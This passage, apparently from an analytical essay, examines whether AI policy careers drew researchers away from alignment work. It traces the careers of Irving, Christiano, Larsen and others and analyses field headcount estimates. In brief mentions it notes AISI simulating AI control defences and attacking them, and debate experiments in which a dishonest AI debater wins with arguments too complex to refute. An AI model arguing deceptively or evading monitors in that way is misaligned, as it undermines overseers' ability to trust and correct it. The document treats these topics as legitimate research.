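Three of the 12 come from computing or engineering, and only one describes a person who could probably have done alignment research straight away. The academic might be a second, since Hazell had in mind an institute that would study how to measure AI capabilities. Hazell was listing examples, so the list doesn't show how many people from each background Open Philanthropy actually supported.

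Still, the worry is about the machine learning researcher. Hazell wrote the list partly to attract applicants to a programme that paid for career changes. A grant from the programme would have taken talent from alignment if it went to a researcher who had been studying why models deceive people, but not if it went to one who had been making chatbots more capable. Even then, one of the subjects Hazell mentioned was AI control, preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Most people would call that technical safety, so a researcher might have moved into "governance" and carried on with very similar work.

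Some employers described an even closer match. BlueDot's *Some talent needs in AI governance* draws on Sam Clarke's interviews with a few people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and with two people about technical work. Technical researchers were "especially undersupplied" if they could answer questions that nobody had yet defined clearly, which takes strategic thinking as well as technical skill. That description would also largely fit a good theoretical alignment researcher. Clarke interviewed only two people about technical work, so this is weak evidence of demand, and it provides little information about how many such researchers policy organisations hired.

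People who recruit for technical governance also encourage scientists and engineers not to rule themselves out. They say most of these jobs don't require a political background or unusually good social skills, and that many people with technical training are better suited to the work than they think. Levin argued similarly in 2022 that able people ruled themselves out of alignment research too quickly. If both are right, more people could do either job than the reply from skills suggests, and their choice between the fields depends more on encouragement.

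### The backgrounds of people who entered policy

A survey of policy workers' degrees and previous jobs would be a much better guide to how many of them could have done alignment research than a list of the profiles employers wanted. Published information about talent in the field is patchy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that there are many gaps and that the only sources on some subjects are outdated or unreliable.

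CSET's founding team gives a very small sample. None of the six people described earlier seems to have been a likely alignment researcher. But if a share *c* of an organisation's staff could do alignment research, the chance of finding none among six people picked at random is

**(1 − c)⁶**

This falls below 5% only when *c* is more than about 39%, so even a random sample of six could not rule out that a third of the staff could have done the research. And founders are not a random sample, because an institute chooses them for their seniority and connections.

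In a 2023 discussion collected in *All of Ras1513's Comments + Replies*, a policy worker in Washington described a larger group to Ras1513. The worker knew perhaps 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and had met about 100 others once or twice. Most had worked in AI policy since before 2022, in fairly ordinary think-tank or government jobs, and only a few spent much time on LessWrong.

That description gives some support to the reply that the two fields needed different skills. LessWrong was a natural place to look for alignment researchers, and people who had built ordinary Washington careers without it were probably not about to become researchers in Berkeley. But the policy worker didn't mention what any of these people had studied, and we can't infer it from their job titles, since a think tank can employ a physicist.

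Figures for applicants have the same limitation. According to GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist*, a job advertisement, applications for each round of its fellowship rose from 300 to 1,500 in a single year. If the share of applicants who could have done alignment research stayed at 5%, their number would have grown from 15 to 75. But alignment's loss depends on the few applicants who get a place, and a fellowship choosing among 1,500 people may well pick those with an unusual mixture of technical and political skills. The share capable of alignment research could therefore be several times higher among fellows than among applicants.

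This evidence is too thin to estimate what share of people in the whole policy field could have done alignment research. A few per cent seems reasonable for congressional offices and lobbying, where jobs seldom require technical ability. For teams that test models, the share could easily be more than half, because the job requires most of the same skills. Policy research falls somewhere between the two, and a survey would help most there, even one that asked only 100 people about their degrees and whether they had ever tried alignment research.

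### Why the overlap probably grew after 2022

In 2017 a machine learning student who went into policy usually had to give up technical work. Models were not yet capable enough for governments to worry much about dangerous abilities. The United States had not yet restricted exports of AI chips, and no law set a threshold for the computing power used in training. A government adviser on AI needed to understand the technology but would have had little reason to run experiments. Alignment research was also more theoretical then, so a mathematician would have found little similar work in a policy office.

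Even in those years, the argument that the two fields needed different skills did not apply to everyone. The few people doing AI strategy research at places such as Oxford worked on abstract questions with little guidance, and some had trained in mathematics or physics. A few such people could have made a difference to alignment when it had only a few dozen researchers. But they were a small part of the hundreds of people 80,000 Hours wrote that AI policy had room for, since most of those jobs were in government.

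After 2022, governments started to write rules that depended on tests and measurements. The people who knew how to design the tests were often already working on safety. By 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of many technically skilled people choosing governance.

Alignment research changed in the same direction. Shah told Wiblin that technical safety teams needed more software engineering relative to machine learning research, although conceptual ability and good research judgement still mattered. A strong software engineer can build tools for an alignment team or for a government institute that tests models without retraining for either. Far more graduates are good software engineers than are good at the kind of mathematics MIRI wanted in 2016, so the number of people who could do either job also grew.

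The number of policy workers who could have done alignment research may have risen more than their share of the policy workforce. Policy organisations also needed more lawyers, lobbyists and legislative staff as governments took more interest in AI, and most of those people would never have been candidates for a research job. For them, the argument that the two fields needed different skills was about as strong in 2024 as in 2017.

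People with technical training no longer had to give up experiments to work on policy, which removed one of their strongest reasons to stay in alignment. The same change made it easier to go back. Someone who has spent two years testing models for a government can return to an alignment team with recent, useful experience, whereas a researcher who has spent those years as a congressional aide would have a lot to relearn.

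## Alignment researchers who moved into policy and government

Geoffrey Irving expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind for the British government. He had worked on AI for ten years and had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he could clearly do alignment research, which is hard to establish for most people who go into policy. He left DeepMind in December 2023, joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a research director in April 2024, and later became its chief scientist.

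In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for the move. First, he thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI. Every existing approach still had milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, so he thought governments needed to understand the risks and help companies agree on safer decisions. Second, he thought technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior researchers, than the rest of AI safety. He wrote that it would be bad if everyone in technical safety did such work, but that a few more people should.

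Irving seems to have joined AISI because he thought he would be most useful there, and advice reinforced that view. He talked to a lot of people before deciding, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. Money is an unlikely motive, given what AI companies pay. Another reason was his day-to-day discomfort that safety work inside an AI company can also speed up AI, though he thought such work was often still worth doing. He wrote this account for AISI's website while it was hiring, so he had little reason to dwell on doubts.

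### Research inside a government

Irving wrote *Reflections on AISI* as he prepared to leave the job. He had assumed that most of the safety research he cared about needed an AI company's models and computing power, and that in government he would only advise on policy. He called this "a bad take" and said there was far more room for independent research than he had thought.

Before he joined, he asked what he would work on if other people were already handling evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. He spent most of his early months on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. His safety cases covered models ranging from those too weak to do severe harm to those capable enough for misalignment to be a concern. AISI also started research on AI control when no developer had control defences in place, so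 its researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defences of this kind.

He still spent much of his time on work other than alignment. At first, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases. By the end, about 20% was on alignment, and he split the rest across most of AISI's research teams. He also advised on policy, and within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024.

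In return, alignment got some government money. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. Irving later reported that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed over 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising, but were £13–17 million short of funding them all. The fund eventually reached £30 million, roughly enough for all of them.

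We can only guess how much of this funding alignment owes to Irving's move. AISI might have set up a similar fund without him. The fund's partners included other governments, companies and philanthropists, some of whom might have given the money to alignment anyway. But if his presence accounted for even a tenth of the £30 million, that would pay for about ten projects, most of which would employ at least one researcher. In the formula for researchers lost, these people count towards G, the number alignment gained because of policy work, and they could easily outnumber the one researcher who left DeepMind.

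### Irving's return, and his advice to others

In 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving government to start an alignment research nonprofit, Resolution, which Coefficient Giving later agreed to fund. He wrote that his reasons for joining government still held. But his partner wanted to be back in the United States, and he could do his work only in the San Francisco Bay Area or London.

Irving took colleagues with him. Resolution named two members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders, and said that more would follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a small research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Resolution says the idea of joining forces came partly from work that Irving's team did with Timaeus while the team was in government. It planned to have the equivalent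 of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

In June 2026, Irving's former colleague Reed, by then an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, asked him whether safety researchers were wrong to stay at AI companies (Reed 2026). Irving said that on the margin they were, and that many of them should join governments. The companies already had a lot of safety researchers, so one more added less there than in a government or a nonprofit. He thought individuals missed this because each believed that nobody else would pursue their research agenda. If they thought of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, they would see that the company would partly make up for their absence and that a government could use their advice on many subjects. He agreed that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

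A government post also gave Irving access that a nonprofit lacks. Some information about AI risks comes from national security agencies, which work more closely with people inside government. Governments also sometimes listen only to other governments. Irving said that when AISI combined its own research with work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or by Apollo Research, foreign officials took the combined work more seriously than they would have if those groups had approached them directly.

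Irving's argument is convincing for a large company in 2026 but much less so for the field in 2018. There were so few researchers then that many were the only person pursuing an idea, and nobody was available to take over. He also has a stake in the conclusion, since he made the move himself and is still keen to recruit for AISI.

### Christiano's two years of testing models

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on alignment theory. In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

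NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes Christiano's government job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. Most people counting safety researchers would still have put him in technical safety. But testing models isn't alignment theory, and few people were as good at alignment theory as he was. His move into government doesn't fully explain his shift away from theory, because he had already started a project to test models for dangerous abilities, which is now part of METR.

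Christiano doesn't seem to have published his reasons for joining the government. Pay is unlikely to have been one, since he had already left OpenAI to found a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that reducing the risk from AI to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. That belief is a good reason to work for a government, but he wrote the statement more than two years after joining the government, to explain a different job.

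By November 2026, Christiano was head of ARC again (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Explaining his decision, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and said he considered ARC's research the most promising single backup. He also thought that people in AI safety undervalued such work. Irving had used much the same reasoning to move in the opposite direction in 2023, when he judged that others were neglecting technical work close to policy.

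Christiano kept a part-time role at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US institute. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the foundation said that as a government adviser he would withdraw from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. The government could still get his advice on other matters, but he would no longer do the evaluation work it had hired him for.

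### A researcher who didn't come back

Thomas Larsen is a better example of what people fear, because he stopped doing technical research. In November 2022, he and two co-authors argued that some alignment researchers should work on "buying time". According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he took part in the programme in summer 2022 under John Wentworth, wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety, and returned that winter to work with Nate Soares of MIRI. He continued his research at MIRI, then left in 2023 to found the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe later ran.

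Larsen had given his reasons before he moved, in the case for buying time. His argument was about where a median researcher's work has the most effect, and it didn't depend on policy being prestigious. He wrote that he had talked to many people in AI governance before launching the group, partly because he worried about acting alone on a project that others thought harmful. The advice was mixed, and some senior people were pessimistic, partly because the group might make political blunders or turn AI into a partisan issue. Policy also offered little financial security, given the centre's later trouble with donors.

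He didn't return to the alignment research he had trained for. MATS lists him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. He has also helped the Long-Term Future Fund choose grants, which may have brought some money to alignment.

Even in this case, the size of the loss is hard to estimate. Larsen had been in alignment for about a year when he left, and nobody knows how good a researcher he would have become. If he was right about how much researchers differ, and about being closer to the median than to the best, the field lost very little when he left. But two experienced researchers had chosen to supervise him, which suggests he had some promise.

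### MIRI changes its priorities

Larsen's former employer, MIRI, soon changed direction as well, announcing that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It planned to continue some alignment research, but had become more doubtful that the work would succeed in time unless policy first slowed AI down.

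In 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum at the Senate by asking those present how likely AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save anyone, but it considered every other plan worse. Levin had changed his mind in 2023 for similar reasons, though he was far less pessimistic.

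It is unclear how many researchers MIRI's change of strategy affected or where they went. MIRI said that it was enlarging its communications team while continuing its research programmes, so the change did not necessarily move anyone from research to policy. Its team for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal reasoners should think and act, had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 because MIRI made no effort to expand it. The main loss to alignment research may have been posts that MIRI never created. That loss would have been serious in 2016, when MIRI had the largest alignment team, but by 2024 the field had hundreds of people and many other employers.

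Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the decision. She supported a short-term push on policy, but thought research was what MIRI did best in the long run and wanted MIRI to hire more people to run experiments. Her alternative was still partly about policy, because she wanted research that would persuade government advisers and help regulators set safety standards. The disagreement was largely over whether MIRI should appeal to the public or have its technical staff supply evidence to officials.

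One reader raised a concern close to the worry about diversion, citing "an increasing push towards policy work" and towards established research programmes. The reader wanted more support for people developing their own ideas about alignment, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original way of attacking the problem. If this rough guess is anywhere near right, losing two such people to policy would remove at least a tenth of them, even if the headcount of the whole field barely changed.

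### An engineer who took the first job

Lucie Philippon moved into AI policy from software engineering and had never been an alignment researcher. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations* describes how Philippon left a software job in the summer of 2023 to look for work in AI safety. Philippon thought every job in the field was extremely competitive and expected to spend a few years building skills and contacts, but found a job organising international policy events in three months.

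Philippon had applied to any training programme, fellowship, entry-level post or other opening that seemed interesting and within reach, while volunteering for CeSIA, Segerie's think tank. A policy expert who needed someone to run an event contacted Segerie, who recommended Philippon. The advertisement had asked for a student with event-planning experience. Philippon was not a student or an event planner, but the expert needed a French speaker who knew about AI safety and could start soon. From January 2024 to February 2025, Philippon organised a seminar for policymakers from around the Pacific and a conference on AI safety alongside the AI summit in Paris.

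The salary was low, and Philippon could not have accepted the job before a grant came through without savings and unemployment benefits. Philippon doesn't mention prestige, and much of the work was writing emails, dealing with suppliers and keeping track of tasks. Knowledge of AI safety mattered mainly at the start, for planning the programme and deciding whom to invite.

Alignment may have lost a useful engineer. Technical teams need people who can build software, and Philippon seems to have been open to any sort of AI safety work. But in late 2023 Philippon had no offer from an alignment team, and this policy job was available. For someone in that position, finding a job quickly may matter more than a career guide's view of which field is more important. Philippon also later thought it would have been wise to insist on a fixed amount of mentoring each week, so policy had its own shortage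 of people to train newcomers.

People can also go from policy into technical work, though well-documented examples are rarer. According to Lawfare, which hosted her on its podcast, Christina Knight was a senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute and then led work on machine learning safety and evaluations at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Her government policy job didn't keep her from doing technical work afterward, but she may have had technical training before she worked in policy, which would make her closer to Irving and Christiano than to a policy specialist who learned machine learning.

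Some researchers spend only a short time in government. David Krueger, the technical safety researcher who had commented on drafts of Brundage's 2017 guide, spent six months helping to set up the UK institute and left in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. A stay that short takes very little away from alignment research if the person goes back to it, and a new institute may need experienced advice most in its first few months.

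### How far these careers generalise

Irving and Christiano were already prominent, so there is enough public information to trace their careers. Their choices are weak evidence about what happened to undecided mathematics students. Irving could leave government and raise a large sum for a new research organisation, and Christiano could return to running the one he had founded. A student who chose a master's degree in public policy in 2019 had no research career to resume, and if she later regretted it, she probably didn't write about it publicly. The cases that would best support the worry about lost talent are therefore the least likely to be on record.

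People are also selective about the motives they share in public. They can respectably say that they moved because a field was neglected, but few would write that they wanted to meet ministers, even if that was part of the reason. Irving does list access to senior officials among the attractions of AISI, though someone could value that access for its influence, its prestige or both.

Another limitation is that Irving, Christiano, Larsen and Philippon all moved in 2023 or 2024. By then, governments had just begun to hire technical staff, and alignment was a much larger field than when 80,000 Hours first recommended policy. Their careers are some evidence of what policy took from an established field, but we can't use them to judge what it took between 2016 and 2022.

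### What a senior departure costs

When a senior researcher leaves, the field may lose more than one person's work, because senior researchers hire and train others. While Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who studied a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems would debate a question, and a person would judge which was right. Barnes tested the idea with people, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the material. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one: a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says there is still no good solution, and supervision of this kind is one of Resolution's main research areas. If he had left for government before hiring her, the field might have discovered the problem later.

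A rough calculation shows how the losses could add up. MATS had 31 trainees and seven mentors in summer 2022, or about 4.4 trainees for each mentor. Suppose a mentor goes into government for two years, misses two rounds a year and has no replacement. The programme then loses about 18 training places. More generally,

**training places lost = s × n × (1 − r) − m**

where *s* is the number of trainees the person would have taken in each round, *n* is the number of rounds missed, *r* is the share of those places that other mentors cover, and *m* is the number of future alignment researchers the person trains in the new job. If other mentors cover half the places and the person trains nine people in government, the net loss is zero.

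Eighteen places would produce fewer than eighteen researchers, since some trainees leave, as Larsen did. A researcher can also keep mentoring after entering government. The MATS page *Paul Christiano* lists his positions at both ARC and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and includes theoretical alignment and technical governance among his subjects.

The values of *r* and *m* depend on where experienced people are scarcest. Irving left DeepMind, a large company with other senior safety researchers. AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, and he thought the junior people could benefit from more experienced advice. He may well have supervised more useful work there than he would have at DeepMind. Christiano was probably harder to replace, because ARC was a small organisation built around his ideas and very few other people could have taught others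 to develop them.

A senior researcher's return to alignment doesn't necessarily help trainees either. Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that Irving left AISI to found, says that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how many new organisations the field can start, and that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs much mentoring, and admits that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. AISI, meanwhile, has to replace Irving and the colleagues who left with him. A new graduate probably had a better chance of learning from Irving while he worked for the government than at Resolution.

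## How many people worked in each field

Headcounts can put rough limits on how much talent alignment lost as a field, which a handful of traceable careers can't show. The most useful pair of counts comes from Stephen McAleese, who writes on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put technical AI safety at about 300 people and non-technical work at about 100. Three months earlier, Levin had guessed 100 to 200 for the technical side. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which McAleese published in September 2025, gives 604 technical people and about 500 non-technical ones. All these figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs).

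McAleese built both counts one organisation at a time. He looked at each group's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, then guessed how many of its people worked on safety. In 2022 he also asked some of the staff and counted people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. That year he gave a range for each entry, and the ranges add up to between 99 and 558 technical people and between 41 and 203 non-technical people. His central totals were 277 and 86, which he rounded up. The 2025 count has no ranges. Its text gives a non-technical total of 500 people, but the entries in its table add up to 489.

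On the headline figures, the technical field doubled in three years while the non-technical field grew almost fivefold. The technical share of the total fell from 75% to about 55%. If a field grows from N₀ people to N₁ in three years, then

**yearly growth = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/3) − 1**

which comes to 26% for technical work and 70% for non-technical work. Anyone who suspects that policy was draining alignment will find these numbers striking. But McAleese's own growth rates are 21% and about 30%, and the gap between 70% and 30% needs explaining.

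### Two lists that cover different things

McAleese got the lower rates by fitting curves to all the years from 2010 to 2025. He reconstructed the earlier years from his 2025 list, which has many more organisations than the 2022 one. Some of the extra organisations were new, but others already existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list.

Sorting the 2025 entries by founding date separates the two. Of the 604 technical people, 223 were at organisations he had listed in 2022, when he counted 197 there. Another 143 were at older groups missing from the first list, such as a Stanford centre with 20 people. The remaining 238 were at groups founded in 2023 or later. For non-technical work, 166 people were at organisations on the 2022 list, up from 76. Another 128 were at older groups that were new to the list, and 195 were at groups founded in 2023 or later.

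This gives several ways to estimate how many people worked in each field in 2022.

| How to count 2022 | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share in 2022 | Yearly growth to 2025, technical and non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded 2022 totals | 300 | 100 | 75% | 26% and 70% |
| His 2022 figures, plus older groups he added later at their 2025 size | 340 | 204 | 63% | 21% and 34% |
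| His 2025 list, with every group that existed in 2022 at its 2025 size | 386 | 294 | 57% | 16% and 18% |

The second and third rows are rough estimates. They probably overstate the 2022 numbers, because many groups must have been smaller then. They also leave out 80 technical and 10 non-technical people whom McAleese put under "other" in 2022. The 80 were mostly independent researchers, trainees and graduate students, and the 2025 list includes hardly any such people.

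Even so, much of the fall from 75% to 55% may come from switching lists. If the true share in 2022 was 63%, the fall was 8 percentage points instead of 20. Policy still grew faster in every row, but the difference in the last row is too small to be meaningful.

Comparing only organisations that appear on both lists avoids the problem of coverage. Among these, the non-technical side more than doubled, while the technical side grew by 13%. But these entries also reflect changes in McAleese's judgement. He raised his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge from 4 people to 25, though someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did work relevant to advanced AI. He lowered his estimate for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 25 to 10, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. With those two corrections, the non-technical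 side would still have grown much faster, by about 94% compared with 17% for the technical side.

Other estimates for 2022 also disagree about the starting share. 80,000 Hours tried three methods that year. Using a database called AI Watch, it counted 196 technical people and 151 in governance and strategy, a technical share of 56%. Adapting an older count by Gavin Leech gave 580 and 100, or 85%, and adapting McAleese's gave 267 and 81, or 77%. 80,000 Hours averaged the three and settled on about 400 people, three-quarters of them technical. McAleese also arrived at 75%, but the two estimates are not independent, because 80,000 Hours partly relied on his. One reader of McAleese's 2022 post thought he had overcounted policy people and that about 55 was more accurate.

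Google Scholar profiles offer a sign of policy's growth that doesn't depend on lists of organisations. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest, and by 2025 there were over 300. Some of them had presumably worked on the subject for years and added the label once it became fashionable.

### How many of the newcomers would have to be lost researchers

Faster growth in policy doesn't mean that policy took anyone from the technical side. Both fields could have recruited from outside, and the technical field did double. It also outgrew McAleese's own forecast: his 2022 model predicted 484 technical people in 2025, and he counted 604. (The forecast came from the shorter list, so part of the surprise is again a matter of coverage.)

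Suppose that without policy careers the technical field would have been 10% larger in 2025. It would have had about 60 more people. The non-technical field gained roughly 390 over the three years, so

**60 / 390 ≈ 15%**

of the gain would have to consist of people who would otherwise have been doing technical safety work. With the made-up shares used earlier for the low case, 3% of those who enter policy are lost researchers. That would be about 12 people, or 2% of the technical field. The high case, at 24%, gives about 94 people, or 16%.

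If policy grew less than the headline figures suggest, the same 60 people would be a larger share of its newcomers. In the second row of the table, the non-technical field gained 285 people, and 21% of them would have to be researchers lost from alignment. In the third row, it gained 195, and the share would be 31%. However, the 390 is a net figure. Some people left policy jobs during those years, so more than 390 people entered and the share needed was lower.

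Whether 15% is plausible depends on where the new people worked. The largest addition was the European AI Office, which McAleese put at 50 people. It oversees the EU's AI Act, and many of its staff are presumably lawyers and officials who would not have become alignment researchers. Another 20 were at Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The most worrying case is probably GovAI, whose count he raised from 10 people to 40, because it does the sort of abstract research that might appeal to a theorist. If half of those 30 extra people could have done technical safety research and would have found a post, the loss there would be 15 people, a quarter of the 60 needed.

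So a loss of 10% seems to be near the upper end of what the counts allow, unless advisers and funders were very good at finding people with technical training. A loss of a few per cent would be hard to notice, because an error of ten people at one large laboratory would hide most of it. The counts also don't show whether the people who left were among the best.

### The UK AI Security Institute is in both tables

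McAleese listed the UK AI Security Institute twice, with 50 technical people and 25 non-technical ones. That's a reasonable way to divide an institute that does both kinds of work, and there is no sign that he counted anybody twice. But the comparison depends heavily on how one classifies a government's technical staff. If the institute's 50 technical people count as policy workers, the technical share in 2025 drops from 55% to 51%. If METR and Apollo Research, which also test models, count as policy too, the share drops to 46%, and policy becomes the larger field. Green-Lowe classed Apollo as governance research, so this way of counting is plausible.

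The 50 posts also weaken the claim that policy took talent from the technical side. A government created them because politicians had started to worry about AI. They account for about a sixth of the technical field's growth since 2022, and are nearly as numerous as the 60 researchers in the calculation above. Some of the people hired, including Irving, came from other safety jobs and so didn't add to the field's total. But if even half were new to safety work, policy would have brought 25 people into the technical field through one institute.

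### Laboratories and early years

The figures for the large AI companies are probably the least reliable. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in 2025, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had used the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates could be too low, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time.

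Nobody seems to have published a newer count of both fields, but a journalist estimated the companies' safety staff in March 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reportedly found 373 people focused on making AI safe, including about 200 at OpenAI. Olson meant to show that this was a small number given how much the companies were spending on more powerful systems. It's still about four times McAleese's figure of 90 technical people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

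The two figures measure different things. A "safety-oriented" role at a company can mean stopping a chatbot from giving out dangerous advice, which few people would call alignment research. But if all 373 were counted as technical, the field would have had nearly 890 people and the technical share would be 64%. A loss of 60 people to policy would then be 7% of the field. An undercount at the companies would therefore exaggerate the share lost to policy, at least for technical safety as a whole.

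The 2025 analysis overcounts the early years because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year since it started in 2010, although AI Impacts thought it had the equivalent of three or four at the end of 2016. A commenter named Daniel, who was around at the time, guessed that at most 30 people in total were doing this kind of research in 2015. The model's figure was about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which is close to what he had done in 2022.

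Because the assumption overstates headcount in the early years, it also understates growth. Under it, an organisation that hired 30 people between 2022 and 2025 adds nothing to the growth rate over that period. This is the other reason the fitted 30% for non-technical work is so far below 70%. It is also slightly odd for McAleese to give a single percentage rate, since he found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. A field growing along a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and a single rate can only be an average.

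Another commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that year was more than 100. The commenter reasoned that he must discover groups years after they start, and that the current field was therefore probably 50–100% larger than his count. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but had also started assuming that each organisation's size stayed constant over time. That assumption alone raises the early figures, so the undercount is probably smaller than the commenter thought.

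These reconstructions are close to useless for 2016 to 2022, when the loss of a few people would have mattered most. By the same method, the 2025 table gives 84 non-technical people in 2016, even though the only large strategy centre then was in Oxford. Estimates made at the time are better, and McAleese collected several in 2022. Todd put the number of people in technical safety at about 30 in 2017, a Vox article gave about 50 in 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 in 2021. These estimates use different definitions, and there is no matching series for policy. Locke's guess of 25 people in applied AI policy in 2022 is about the best available figure.

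### How many of the technical people work on alignment?

A loss that seems small compared with 604 technical people could be large compared with the number who work on alignment. In *PSA* (June 2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued that this number was tiny. Both work on AI safety, but not on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, and they wanted to correct that impression.

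Their original title stated that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called it "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody was *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. The two added words matter because far more people are trying to make today's models behave well, or studying why they sometimes don't, than are looking for a method that would work on a system much smarter than its makers.

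Nguyen and Barnett could name only a few groups that met the narrower description: Christiano's nonprofit ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working alone. They ended the list with question marks. They thought most of the rest of the safety community did indirect work, such as evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations of how models can go wrong. They didn't think this was necessarily a mistake.

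The most substantial reply was apparently Christiano's, and its views on ARC and on existing methods are very close to those he gave in public that November. He estimated that "a few hundred people" did research he would class as direct alignment work. He included people who study how to supervise models on tasks that are hard to check, how honesty learned in one setting carries over to others, what happens inside a model, and how models misbehave under pressure. He thought many of the resulting techniques would stay useful as AI became more powerful. Excluding such work because it might not scale forever would stretch the definition.

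Christiano, who founded ARC, the first organization on the list, agreed that foundational work was underrated. But he had spent a lot of time on the arguments for dismissing everything else and found them unpersuasive. He said that if asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest deliberately building misaligned models to study them. Nguyen and Barnett had classed "understanding misalignment" as indirect work, though they allowed that it should perhaps count in part.

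Other commenters under *PSA* tried to identify the source of the disagreement. One pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" could mean finding a technique that works on AI of any ability, or one that works on the first superintelligent systems, which might then have time to figure out how to align their successors. The second may be much easier. The same commenter thought it inconsistent to count DeepMind's work on debate, which isn't expected to work at every level of ability, but leave out similar research elsewhere.

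Another commenter gave two reasons for the narrow definition without fully endorsing it. We may learn little about aligning superintelligent models from what works on current ones, and researchers who set out to align current models will tend to pick methods that succeed because the models are weak. Someone else proposed the term "meta-alignment" for research that isn't itself a plan for aligning AI but might help find one, and put most of the work at Redwood Research and Anthropic in that category. They thought the field had quietly shifted from alignment to meta-alignment, which is different from saying that almost nobody works on alignment.

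McAleese's 2025 table fits both estimates reasonably well. He gave each organisation one category, and the totals come out as follows.

| Category | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, including Google DeepMind and several training programmes | 190 |
| Interpretability, including all of Anthropic's 40 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
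| AI security | 21 |
| Agent foundations and other alignment theory | 12 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Everything else | 26 |

The theory row has 12 people, or 2% of the field. Even with a few researchers at DeepMind and in universities added, "almost nobody" would be a fair description. Interpretability and the two rows on the safety of language models and reinforcement learning total 233 people, and adding some of the miscellaneous group gives Christiano's few hundred. The categories are crude, since Anthropic's safety staff don't all work on interpretability, but the disagreement seems to be much more about which rows to include than about how many people are in them.

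### Other technical work competes for the same people

If 300 people do direct alignment research, a loss of 60 people to policy would equal 20% of that group, compared with 10% of technical safety as a whole. But it's unlikely that all 60 would have chosen alignment. If they had divided among the areas of technical safety as other people did, about 30 would have gone into alignment, or about 10% of the people working on it.

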